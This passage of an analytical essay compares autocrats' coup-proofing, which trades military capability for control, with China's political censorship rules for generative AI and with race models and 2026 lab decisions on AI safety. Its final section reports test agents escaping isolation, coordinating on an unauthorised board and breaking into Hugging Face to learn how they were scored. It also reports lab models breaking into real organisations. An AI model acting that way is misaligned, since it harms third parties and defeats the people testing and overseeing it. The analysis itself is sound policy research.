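Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, goes further and argues that the risk of a coup stays high despite coup-proofing. In the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, he found that coups became less common, but rulers also stayed in office longer, and their risk of falling to a coup at some point in their tenure stayed the same, even in coup-proofed autocracies. In an invented example, a ruler with a 10 percent chance of being overthrown each year has a 41 percent chance of falling within five years. If coup-proofing cuts the yearly risk to 2 percent and he stays for thirty years, his chance of falling is 45 percent. He is no safer over his whole career, but any ruler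 would prefer the second case. Albrecht himself accepts that coup-proofing gives rulers more time.

It is also unclear how much counterbalancing matters compared with other factors. Gassebner and his co-authors tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, running more than three million versions of their statistical model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, said that his own research, including that study, had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as protection against coups. Economic growth might protect a ruler better than a new militia would, but it is harder to achieve.

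Rulers are probably right to see skilled officers as dangerous, though. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* reports that American training for foreign militaries can make coup attempts more common and more likely to succeed, particularly in states with few civilian institutions to balance the army. This supports Talmadge against Quinlivan, who thought professional training made officers too cautious to attempt a coup. The United States may train more officers in unstable countries, so some of those coups might have happened anyway.

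### When the foreign threat grows

Rulers who weaken their armies out of fear might stop if they faced a more dangerous foreign enemy, and stopping might also be safer then. Sudduth describes an argument by McMahon and Branislav Slantchev that officers who seize power also inherit the war. A worse enemy makes ruling less attractive, so a ruler facing a severe threat can strengthen his army without increasing the danger of a coup. In their view, he is in danger when he is unsure how serious the threat is, because he may build a much stronger army than he needs.

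Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. They argue that war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. Officers at the front, for instance, are far from the capital and busy with the enemy. This could help explain why Saddam loosened his control only late in the war with Iran. But insecure rulers may also avoid long wars or fall before a war becomes long, in which case the finding would overstate how much long wars reduce the risk.

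Civil wars seem to have the opposite effect. In data for 1950–2011, Curtis Bell and Sudduth found that coup attempts were more likely during civil wars, especially when strong rebels threatened the government's survival, though the attempts failed more often. Officers who expect the regime to lose the war may decide that a coup adds little to the risk they already face. A ruler can therefore strengthen his army more safely when the enemy is distant than when it is near the capital and may give the army a reason to remove him.

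Neither study measures whether rulers relaxed their controls. Stalin's behaviour suggests that a ruler can change course several times in a few years. Germany was rearming, and in November 1936 it signed a pact with Japan against international communism. In June 1937 Stalin had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, his leading military thinker, shot with seven other commanders. By the end of 1938 the purge had removed three of the country's five marshals, and more than 30,000 officers had lost their posts. Stalin had also brought back political commissars with authority equal to that of commanders.

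Stalin seems to have thought the foreign danger was a reason to purge the army. The charges against Tukhachevsky included spying for Germany. There is no good evidence of such a plot, but some historians believe Stalin really feared that foreign agents had recruited his officers. If they are right, foreign rivalry led him to do more coup-proofing, because an enemy abroad made treason at home seem more likely.

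The Red Army then fought badly in Finland in the winter of 1939–1940, losing about 127,000 dead to Finland's roughly 26,000. Stalin restored sole authority to commanders in August 1940 and released some of the imprisoned officers, including Konstantin Rokossovsky, who later commanded a front at Stalingrad. But when Germany invaded in June 1941, Stalin first tightened control again. He brought the commissars back in July and had the commander of his western front shot. He restored commanders' sole authority only in October 1942, after sixteen months of war and enormous losses.

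The purge doesn't explain all of the Soviet defeats in 1941. By then the army was about three times as large as in 1938, so it would have been short of experienced officers even if Stalin had never arrested any. It had also beaten the Japanese decisively in Mongolia in August 1939, after the purge. But Stalin chose to remove trained commanders while he was expanding the army.

### Keeping the weak army

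A ruler facing a foreign threat can keep his army weak to prevent a coup if he has another way to defend himself. Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue that coup-proofed regimes look for substitutes for a good army, and may form alliances or seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They found support for this in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001. They note that in Iraq, Saddam feared larger conventional forces would endanger his regime, and he used chemical weapons to support the army he had.

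One of their estimates gives a minority regime a 98.4 percent chance of having nuclear weapons, against 42.6 percent for other regimes. Very few states had nuclear weapons in those years, so these figures must apply to a state that was already very likely to have them for other reasons, rather than to states in general. South Africa under apartheid was a minority regime that built them, but one or two such cases can strongly influence the estimate. Data on secret weapons programmes are also doubtful, although the authors think missing programmes would make the pattern harder to find.

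The connection with alliances could run the other way. Brown and colleagues discuss the political scientist Hillel Frisch's argument that a powerful patron allows a ruler to divide his army. South Vietnam fits at least partly, since American protection let Thieu keep unreliable generals. In either case, a ruler with a good substitute can resist foreign pressure to reform. AI would be another substitute if Xi wants it to make up for weak officers, as the Foreign Affairs study of Chinese military purchases suggested.

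Syria's regime depended heavily on substitutes. Bashar al-Asad inherited his father's overlapping forces in 2000, along with a chemical arsenal. When a rebellion broke out in 2011, much of the army was unreliable, and he survived with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force. On 27 November 2024 a rebel coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. It took Aleppo, one of Syria's two largest cities, within days. Asad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but many units were already leaving their posts. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Asad fled to Russia.

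By then Russia was occupied in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah that autumn. Asad's allies could not or would not save him a second time, and he lost power to rebels in less than two weeks. Coup-proofing does not fully explain the collapse, because his army had also been through thirteen years of war and its conscripts were poor and badly paid. But his father's system, under which the Asads had held off coups for 54 years, was designed to stop officers from taking Damascus and did very little to make ordinary soldiers defend the city. Scholars saw something similar in Tunisia in 2011, where President Ben Ali had favoured the police and kept his army small and short of money, and its officers lost little by abandoning him.

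### Did politics really ruin these armies?

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Armies of Sand* (2019) that politicisation explains less about the weakness of Arab armies than most people suppose. He accepts that it produced bad generals and poor morale, but junior officers also often failed to improvise, manoeuvre or pass on accurate information. Pollack thinks culture, particularly how people learned to behave at school and at work, explains more of this. In Egypt, one of his main examples, leaders removed many political generals and trained the army seriously after its defeat in 1967. The army crossed the Suez Canal very well in 1973, but the old problems returned once the rehearsed part of the plan was over.

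Pollack could say the same about Iraq's scripted offensives of 1988. A defender of Talmadge might reply that junior officers who have spent their careers waiting for orders will not learn initiative in a few years. Culture also does not easily explain why the Republican Guard fought so much better than the rest of the Iraqi army, or why some South Vietnamese divisions fought so much better than others. Pollack's objection is strongest as a warning against overestimating the effect of coup-proofing. If Arab armies would have struggled anyway, their rulers gave up less fighting power for safety than a list of their defeats suggests. This also affects the statistics, because Arab states fought in several of the largest wars between 1967 and 1999.

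Dan Reiter, a political scientist, raises a different objection in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020). He argues that rulers can protect themselves without ruining their armies, because some methods of coup-proofing do little military harm. A ruler might indoctrinate his officers or pay them well and still promote the best ones. The AI equivalent would be a safety tax close to zero. North Vietnam's army, which was both indoctrinated and effective, supports Reiter's argument, as does Narang and Talmadge's finding that ideological training made no significant difference.

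Money is a less certain solution. Sudduth reports that higher military spending is associated with more successful coups, since a well-funded army is better equipped to seize power. Officers may also attack first if they expect the ruler to cut their privileges. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best way to prevent coups depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers, who have different reasons and opportunities to rebel. A ruler may not know which group to worry about. Indoctrination probably needs a party that officers take seriously, which Hanoi had and Diem did not. So Reiter seems right that there is a way out of the tradeoff between control and capability, but it may be hardest to use for the rulers who most need it.

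The hardest statistical problem is that weak regimes may both coup-proof and lose wars. A poor country with bad schools and corrupt ministries is likely to have frightened rulers and ineffective soldiers, even if neither causes the other. In several hundred battles fought between 1898 and 1987, armies from richer countries regularly outperformed those from poorer ones. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, studied why democracies tend to do well in war. They found that good relations between soldiers and civilians mattered, but so did education and skills, which are hard to separate from wealth.

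Narang and Talmadge controlled for material capabilities and still found an effect, though no study can control for everything that makes a state weak. Comparisons within one army, like those in Iraq and South Vietnam, avoid much of this problem. The laboratory experiment avoids it entirely, but it shows only that the fear of a coup changes whom leaders choose, not how much a real army suffers. The bias may also be smaller than it looks, because coup-proofing may partly be a sign of strength. A purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, so some rulers wait until their officers are too divided to resist, and the most fragile regimes may often not dare to purge.

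Studies of war also leave out wars that never happened. Powell (2014) argues in *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force* that counterbalancing takes resources from the regular army and makes its units harder to coordinate. But it also protects the ruler from coups, so he has less need to start a conflict abroad to distract people from problems at home. Global data for 1962–2000 support this argument. Some badly weakened armies are therefore missing from the battle statistics, and their rulers may have been protected for decades without finding out how poorly those armies would fight.

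## China's political controls on generative AI

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public generative AI services, which produce text, images or similar content, to keep forbidden political material out of their output. This is the nearest existing case of an autocracy accepting tradeoffs to control AI. But the rules mostly cover the content of AI output, so they are better evidence about content control than about controllability.

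### What a company must do before release

China's basic rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

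*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this registration in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. These counts leave out companies that gave up or were still waiting. Article 2 of the rules exempts companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, although Pan and Xu describe the rules as requiring approval of every Chinese model before release.

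A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets the pass marks, which the Measures do not contain. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The 2025 standard's code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction lists registration among its uses.

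The standard lists 31 risks. The first is incitement to subvert state power, but others include discrimination, invasion of privacy, theft of trade secrets and unhelpful answers. Developers in any country would want to avoid many of these, so only part of the burden of compliance comes from political control.

Screening starts with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample again after collection, then filter everything it keeps. Assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, by hand, and at least 96 percent must pass. They also run an automated check on at least a tenth of the data, where at least 98 percent must pass.

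The finished model then faces three tests.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by blocking politics altogether. In a sample of 300 questions it should answer, the model may refuse no more than 15. This cap makes censorship harder to build but also limits how much it damages the product.

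After release, the company must maintain a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it at least once a week, and have staff monitor the service. It must also suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. Pan and Xu describe a CAC enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters.

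It is less clear how strictly officials apply the numbers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that its more stringent parts are enforceable given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers. Some test results also suggest a gap between the standard and practice. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 refused 67.6 percent of risky questions and its general-purpose model V3 refused 59.8 percent. Even the best model in the comparison refused only about 78 percent. However, the testers used their own questions, so DeepSeek might still have passed the official test. R1 also gave almost no harmful answers, even when it didn't refuse.

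The developers also helped write the standard. Its drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies presumably used the opportunity to keep the requirements manageable.

### From the draft to the final rules

The CAC first proposed stricter rules in a draft published on 11 April 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). It issued the final version three months later.

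| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Services to the public; other research, development and use exempt |
| General aim | Support for Chinese innovation | Equal weight for development and security, with "tolerant and cautious" regulation |
| Political content | Must reflect socialist values; no subversion, separatism or content that may upset economic or social order | Same core; adds harm to national security, national interests and the nation's image; drops economic order |
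| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures to make output more accurate |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve truth and accuracy |
| Security assessment | Every service to the public | Only services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Real names required; no profiling from what they type | Neither clause; no collection of unnecessary personal information |
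| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, retrain with no deadline and report it to the authorities |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No amount; warnings, orders to correct and suspension |
| Foreign services | No separate clause | CAC can have other agencies block services that break the rules |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,000, a negligible sum for Alibaba. The draft's real-name rule cited the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. Even the change in scope is uncertain, because the draft's Chinese wording can also mean that the rules cover development only when a company uses it to serve the public. If so, the final version made an existing limit explicit.

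The final rules are also stricter in places. Companies have to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, which the draft did not require. The political clause is almost unchanged, but slightly expanded.

### Did competition soften them?

TAG Alliances' legal commentary *China’s New Measures on Generative AI Services* (2023) calls the final requirements "softer and more business/innovation friendly" than the draft. The timing is consistent with competition having influenced the change. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, China began blocking it in February 2023, and Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own versions when the draft appeared. The CAC took comments until 10 May. Guarini Global's *Unveiling China Generative AI Regulation* notes that industry members and legal experts had already discussed the draft publicly.

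The list of signatories may be better evidence. The CAC published the draft alone, but seven departments issued the final Measures, including the economic planning commission and the science and industry ministries. Those departments are responsible for growth and technology more than for censorship. The final text also has new articles that promise shared computing resources, public training data and support for Chinese chips.

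Some of the changes have a simpler explanation, though. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and in 2023 no developer anywhere could guarantee true output. Even a regulator with no foreign rival would have had to drop the demand for it or ban the technology. Fear of falling behind the United States is also hard to separate from an ordinary wish for economic growth, since both lead to the same clauses.

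The 2025 national standard contains much more detail than its 2024 draft, although it appeared after DeepSeek had begun to compete closely with American companies. This suggests that competition did not steadily weaken the rules. It seems most plausible that economic and technological ambition narrowed the scope of the 2023 rules and removed some demands that developers could not meet, but did not make the government give up political censorship, the part that protected the regime.

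### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. BaiChuan refused most often but had an inaccuracy rate of only about 8 percent,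 so models that refuse more questions do not always give more false answers.

Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect, so its low figure suggests that the rules increased refusals. But ChatGLM is only one model, and it came from an academic group that may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu stress that their study does not establish cause.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests about political activity that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people act together, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where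 censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets.

However, developers have not copied the state's priorities exactly, as some models also refused criticism that would not help anyone organise. Liu and colleagues suggest that refusing too much is safer for a company that could be punished for refusing too little. DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly out of similar caution about a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

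*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) confirms that models from Chinese companies refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. But censorship does not explain every refusal, because the study sometimes counted a response as a refusal when the model only stated that it did not know the person. Two Russian models also had very high refusal rates when the questions were in Russian, so China is probably not the only autocracy whose AI companies censor their products.

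Favourable answers are even weaker evidence of regulation. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open model's answers about China's institutions and leaders more positive. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Neither American company has to follow China's rules on training data, but their models learned from an internet that Beijing had already filled with its own material. Chinese developers therefore get some of the political benefit without doing anything extra.

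### What the controls cost in ability

The best measurement of lost capability comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 63.7 percent on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, while V3, the company's earlier model, scored 68.0 percent. DeepSeek attributes the drop mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after safety training. It says R1 could have scored over 70 percent without this training, a difference of more than six percentage points.

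The figure probably overstates how much political censorship reduced R1's performance, because safety training also covers topics such as violence and crime, and the paper does not identify the questions R1 refused. But DeepSeek reports no similar comparison for other subjects, so R1 may also have lost a little ability in those without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

Any such loss can't have been very large. The released R1 scored 91.8 percent on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 86.5 percent for V3. It scored 79.8 percent on a demanding American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. A ruler who wanted a model to do mathematics or write software would have given up very little. DeepSeek also accepted a slight drop in performance to stop R1 from mixing languages in its reasoning, a change unrelated to political control.

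Censored models often still have the knowledge they withhold. In such cases, training has changed what the model will say more than what it can work out. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compares models that all recognise the same sensitive political content but respond to it differently. The Chinese model GLM answered accurately, while Qwen and DeepSeek mostly produced propaganda. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese.

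Censorship also varies a great deal between models from the same company. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and gave them to V3. V3 gave stock answers praising China to 12.9 percent of them and refused 0.5 percent. Selecting prompts that R1 had censored exaggerates the difference. Still, DeepSeek released both models after the Measures took effect, and R1, the more capable model, censored far more of these prompts. If content control seriously conflicted with capability, we would expect the opposite.

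New training can weaken control, though, and developers then have to do more safety training. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) covers smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This training improved their reasoning, but it lowered their accuracy at recognising risky content by about two percentage points and made them worse at refusing it. Further safety training raised the average accuracy of seven R1 models at recognising risks from about 74 to 84 percent.

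### Chips and budgets

Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and usually less money. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800 processors, chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with United States export limits. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of training R1 at $294,000, excluding the much larger cost of training V3 first. If a Chinese model scores lower overall than an American one, the cause might be chips, money or data rather than censorship.

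A chip shortage should make a model worse at everything, while political rules should mainly affect political questions. Pan and Xu therefore looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects the government lets people discuss, and found a much smaller gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the same model on the same hardware refused more often when a request named China, which neither chips nor budgets can explain. DeepSeek's estimate of how much safety training reduced R1's performance also holds the hardware fixed.

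These comparisons are good evidence about refusals, but they leave out two other burdens that might be larger. Screening the training data could also remove useful material, and none of these studies compared the same model trained on screened and unscreened data. Compliance also takes staff and time. A company that waits weeks for registration may lose customers to a faster competitor, but none of the studies measures the delay. The total burden of political control is therefore unknown, although R1's results suggest that it did not keep a good Chinese developer far from the frontier in early 2025.

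### Loss of control in official texts

The national standard lists 31 risks, and loss of control is not among them. It does require companies to check models for backdoors, meaning hidden ways to trigger behaviour that the operator did not intend, and to guard against malicious instructions in what users type. Services used in critical infrastructure or automatic control need extra protection. But the standard includes no test of whether a model stops when its operator tells it to.

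Chinese officials do take loss of control over AI seriously elsewhere. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the same standards committee published in September 2024, warns that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Western safety researchers have similar fears, but the framework is guidance and does not require any company to hold back a model.

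Chinese officials use the word "controllable" in more than one sense. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo meeting that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. At the same meeting he called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software, by which Chinese officials mean technology that foreigners can't cut off. Making AI controllable in this latter sense protects China from American sanctions and could be entirely compatible with building the most powerful system possible.

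China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services come closer to regulating behaviour. They cover products such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over any conversation about suicide. These measures can hurt the company by making its product less attractive. But they are meant to protect users from becoming dependent on a machine, and a model could follow all of them even if its operators had little control over it in other work.

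The government could also keep AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, out of its offices. This would resemble Syria's practice of keeping most of its tank brigades away from the capital. It would limit where officials could use capable systems without requiring developers to build weaker ones. The motive might simply be to protect state secrets.

None of the studies or official texts discussed here reports that a measure against loss of control has delayed or weakened a leading Chinese model.

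### When political control speeds up AI

Political control can also help AI companies. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined data on Chinese facial recognition software companies with government contracts and records of local unrest since the early 2010s. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition, and the purchases seem to have reduced later unrest.

The companies that won these contracts then produced more new software, for both commercial customers and the state, and were more likely to export. Companies without contracts did not detectably suffer. Earlier work by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman suggests that the winners did better partly because companies that work for the police get access to huge amounts of surveillance video and can use what they learn from it to build commercial products.

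Better facial recognition makes the ruler safer, so his fear of being overthrown leads him to pay for innovation. He faces no trade-off between capability and control in this case, because a camera that gets better at recognising protesters does not become more dangerous to him, as an officer who gets better at his job might.

The finding may not extend to chatbots. Police video is much more useful to a facial recognition company than to a company that trains language models. Chatbots also give citizens information and help that the regime may not want them to have, while facial recognition mostly gives the state information about citizens. The same government could therefore slow the development of chatbots with its rules while speeding up facial recognition with its money. No study discussed here estimates the net effect.

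### From content control to controllability

China's rules show that an autocracy will accept some loss of AI capability, and some extra work for its companies, to protect itself politically, and that it may keep doing so during a technological race.

China's censorship rules do not show that its government would accept less capable AI to make it more controllable. The losses from censorship have been small, at least where anyone has measured them, and they fall mostly on companies and users. A ruler who weakened the AI that his own army or police relied on would bear the loss himself. The rules are also meant to prevent popular unrest rather than to guard against danger from the AI itself.

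A model can meet the standard while answering one in twenty of the questions it should refuse. This may be good enough for censorship, since a few forbidden answers to scattered users will not bring down the government. But a system that ignored one in twenty orders to stop would not be under control in any useful sense. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick, so a company can pass a refusal test without making its controls robust. Reliable control might reduce performance by far more than the few points that R1 lost.

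China could still use parts of this system to keep AI under human control. Its regulator already registers AI services, requires tests before release and sends inspectors to companies, and it could add tests of controllability. Article 2 currently exempts systems that are not offered to the public, including the newest models inside laboratories. A ruler who feared that AI itself might escape his control would want to restrict those systems first.

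## AI developers under competition, 2025–2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, each stopped or delayed training while they worked on keeping their systems under control. Nobody seems to have documented a similar decision in an autocracy, so these companies' decisions are the clearest evidence of what developers will give up for control when rivals are close behind. They are private firms in a democracy, and falling behind would lose them customers rather than a country. But they have to choose between speed and safety under heavy competition, as a ruler in an AI race would.

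### Why racing teams cut corners

Theorists worked on this choice long before anyone had to make it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

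score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it was going to win anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

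(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety. Adding more teams makes each one less careful, because a team that will probably lose risks little by being reckless.

Which teams take risks depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the weak ones cut corners on safety because they can't win otherwise. If all teams know each other's capability, the leader sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. At that level the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader can therefore be more careful when its margin is wider. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when µ = 2.

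| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams can reduce the risk when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues thought developers in 2013 were close to the top row, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their test scores, which puts them nearer the bottom row.

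### Luck, leads and risk compensation

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

P(state 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures how strongly a lead determines who wins the race. When m is near zero, the winner is almost random, so a state gains very little by cutting corners and both states stay careful. When m is large, a tiny lead settles the race and safety usually collapses. In one simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, mainly because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

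Their example of a state that could not see this is the United States in the late 1950s. The Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America rushed to build its own. By 1961 America had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do, partly because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy racing an autocracy will therefore lower its own standards too. The assumption is plausible for accidents that kill citizens, but less so for an AI that might overthrow the ruler.

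A closer race can be less risky. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a very hostile state that is only somewhat behind may gamble on deploying a dangerous technology. In that case, the shared risk falls if the state catches up. A less hostile or weaker laggard waits until it has caught up before deploying the technology.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

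performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If it is high, a better system is much harder to make safe. If developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β, because performance then grows faster than safety. A small subsidy to one developer can also reduce safety. A huge subsidy increases it, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful.

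Even a breakthrough in safety research may not help much. Companies that can make the same system more safely may build a more powerful one instead, and competition can cancel the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of a model by Trager and others, calls this risk compensation. Small breakthroughs help most where companies were already pushing performance as far as they could, because those companies can't trade the added safety for more performance.

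Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the race among American labs. Three labs are moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A month's delay gives safety research more time, which in his main case lowers the total hazard. A racing lab will accept the delay only if it lowers that hazard by at least

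Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, and π is leadership's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures the sum is about 8.3 percent a month, and competition for leadership accounts for 7.5 points of that. Labs under a common rule would accept the delay for 0.25 percent. They would take 69 months to finish, with a 6 percent risk of catastrophe, while racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent risk.

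If only one lab slows to the speed of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the common rule would bring. If every lab instead raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls only to about 54 percent, because the labs also speed up.

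None of this shows that real labs race so hard. Gan took the 75 percent risk from another group's scenario and chose κ so that the labs in his model would put half their computing power into research. When he starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the gap is much smaller. The models agree that a lone developer usually has a weak reason to slow down.

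### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

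This resembles the leader's behavior in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when everyone's capability is public. How much safety a developer maintains depends on its lead, and a developer without a lead keeps building. Dropping the pledge required no time or money from Anthropic, and it spared the company a burden that might have come later and could have been ruinous.

### Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

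Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scoring them.

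OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). The attack may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra and thought the model might reach the most dangerous level on its scale for cyberattacks. It later concluded that Astra did reach that level, but began the release on 3 September with limits on the most dangerous functions.

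On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

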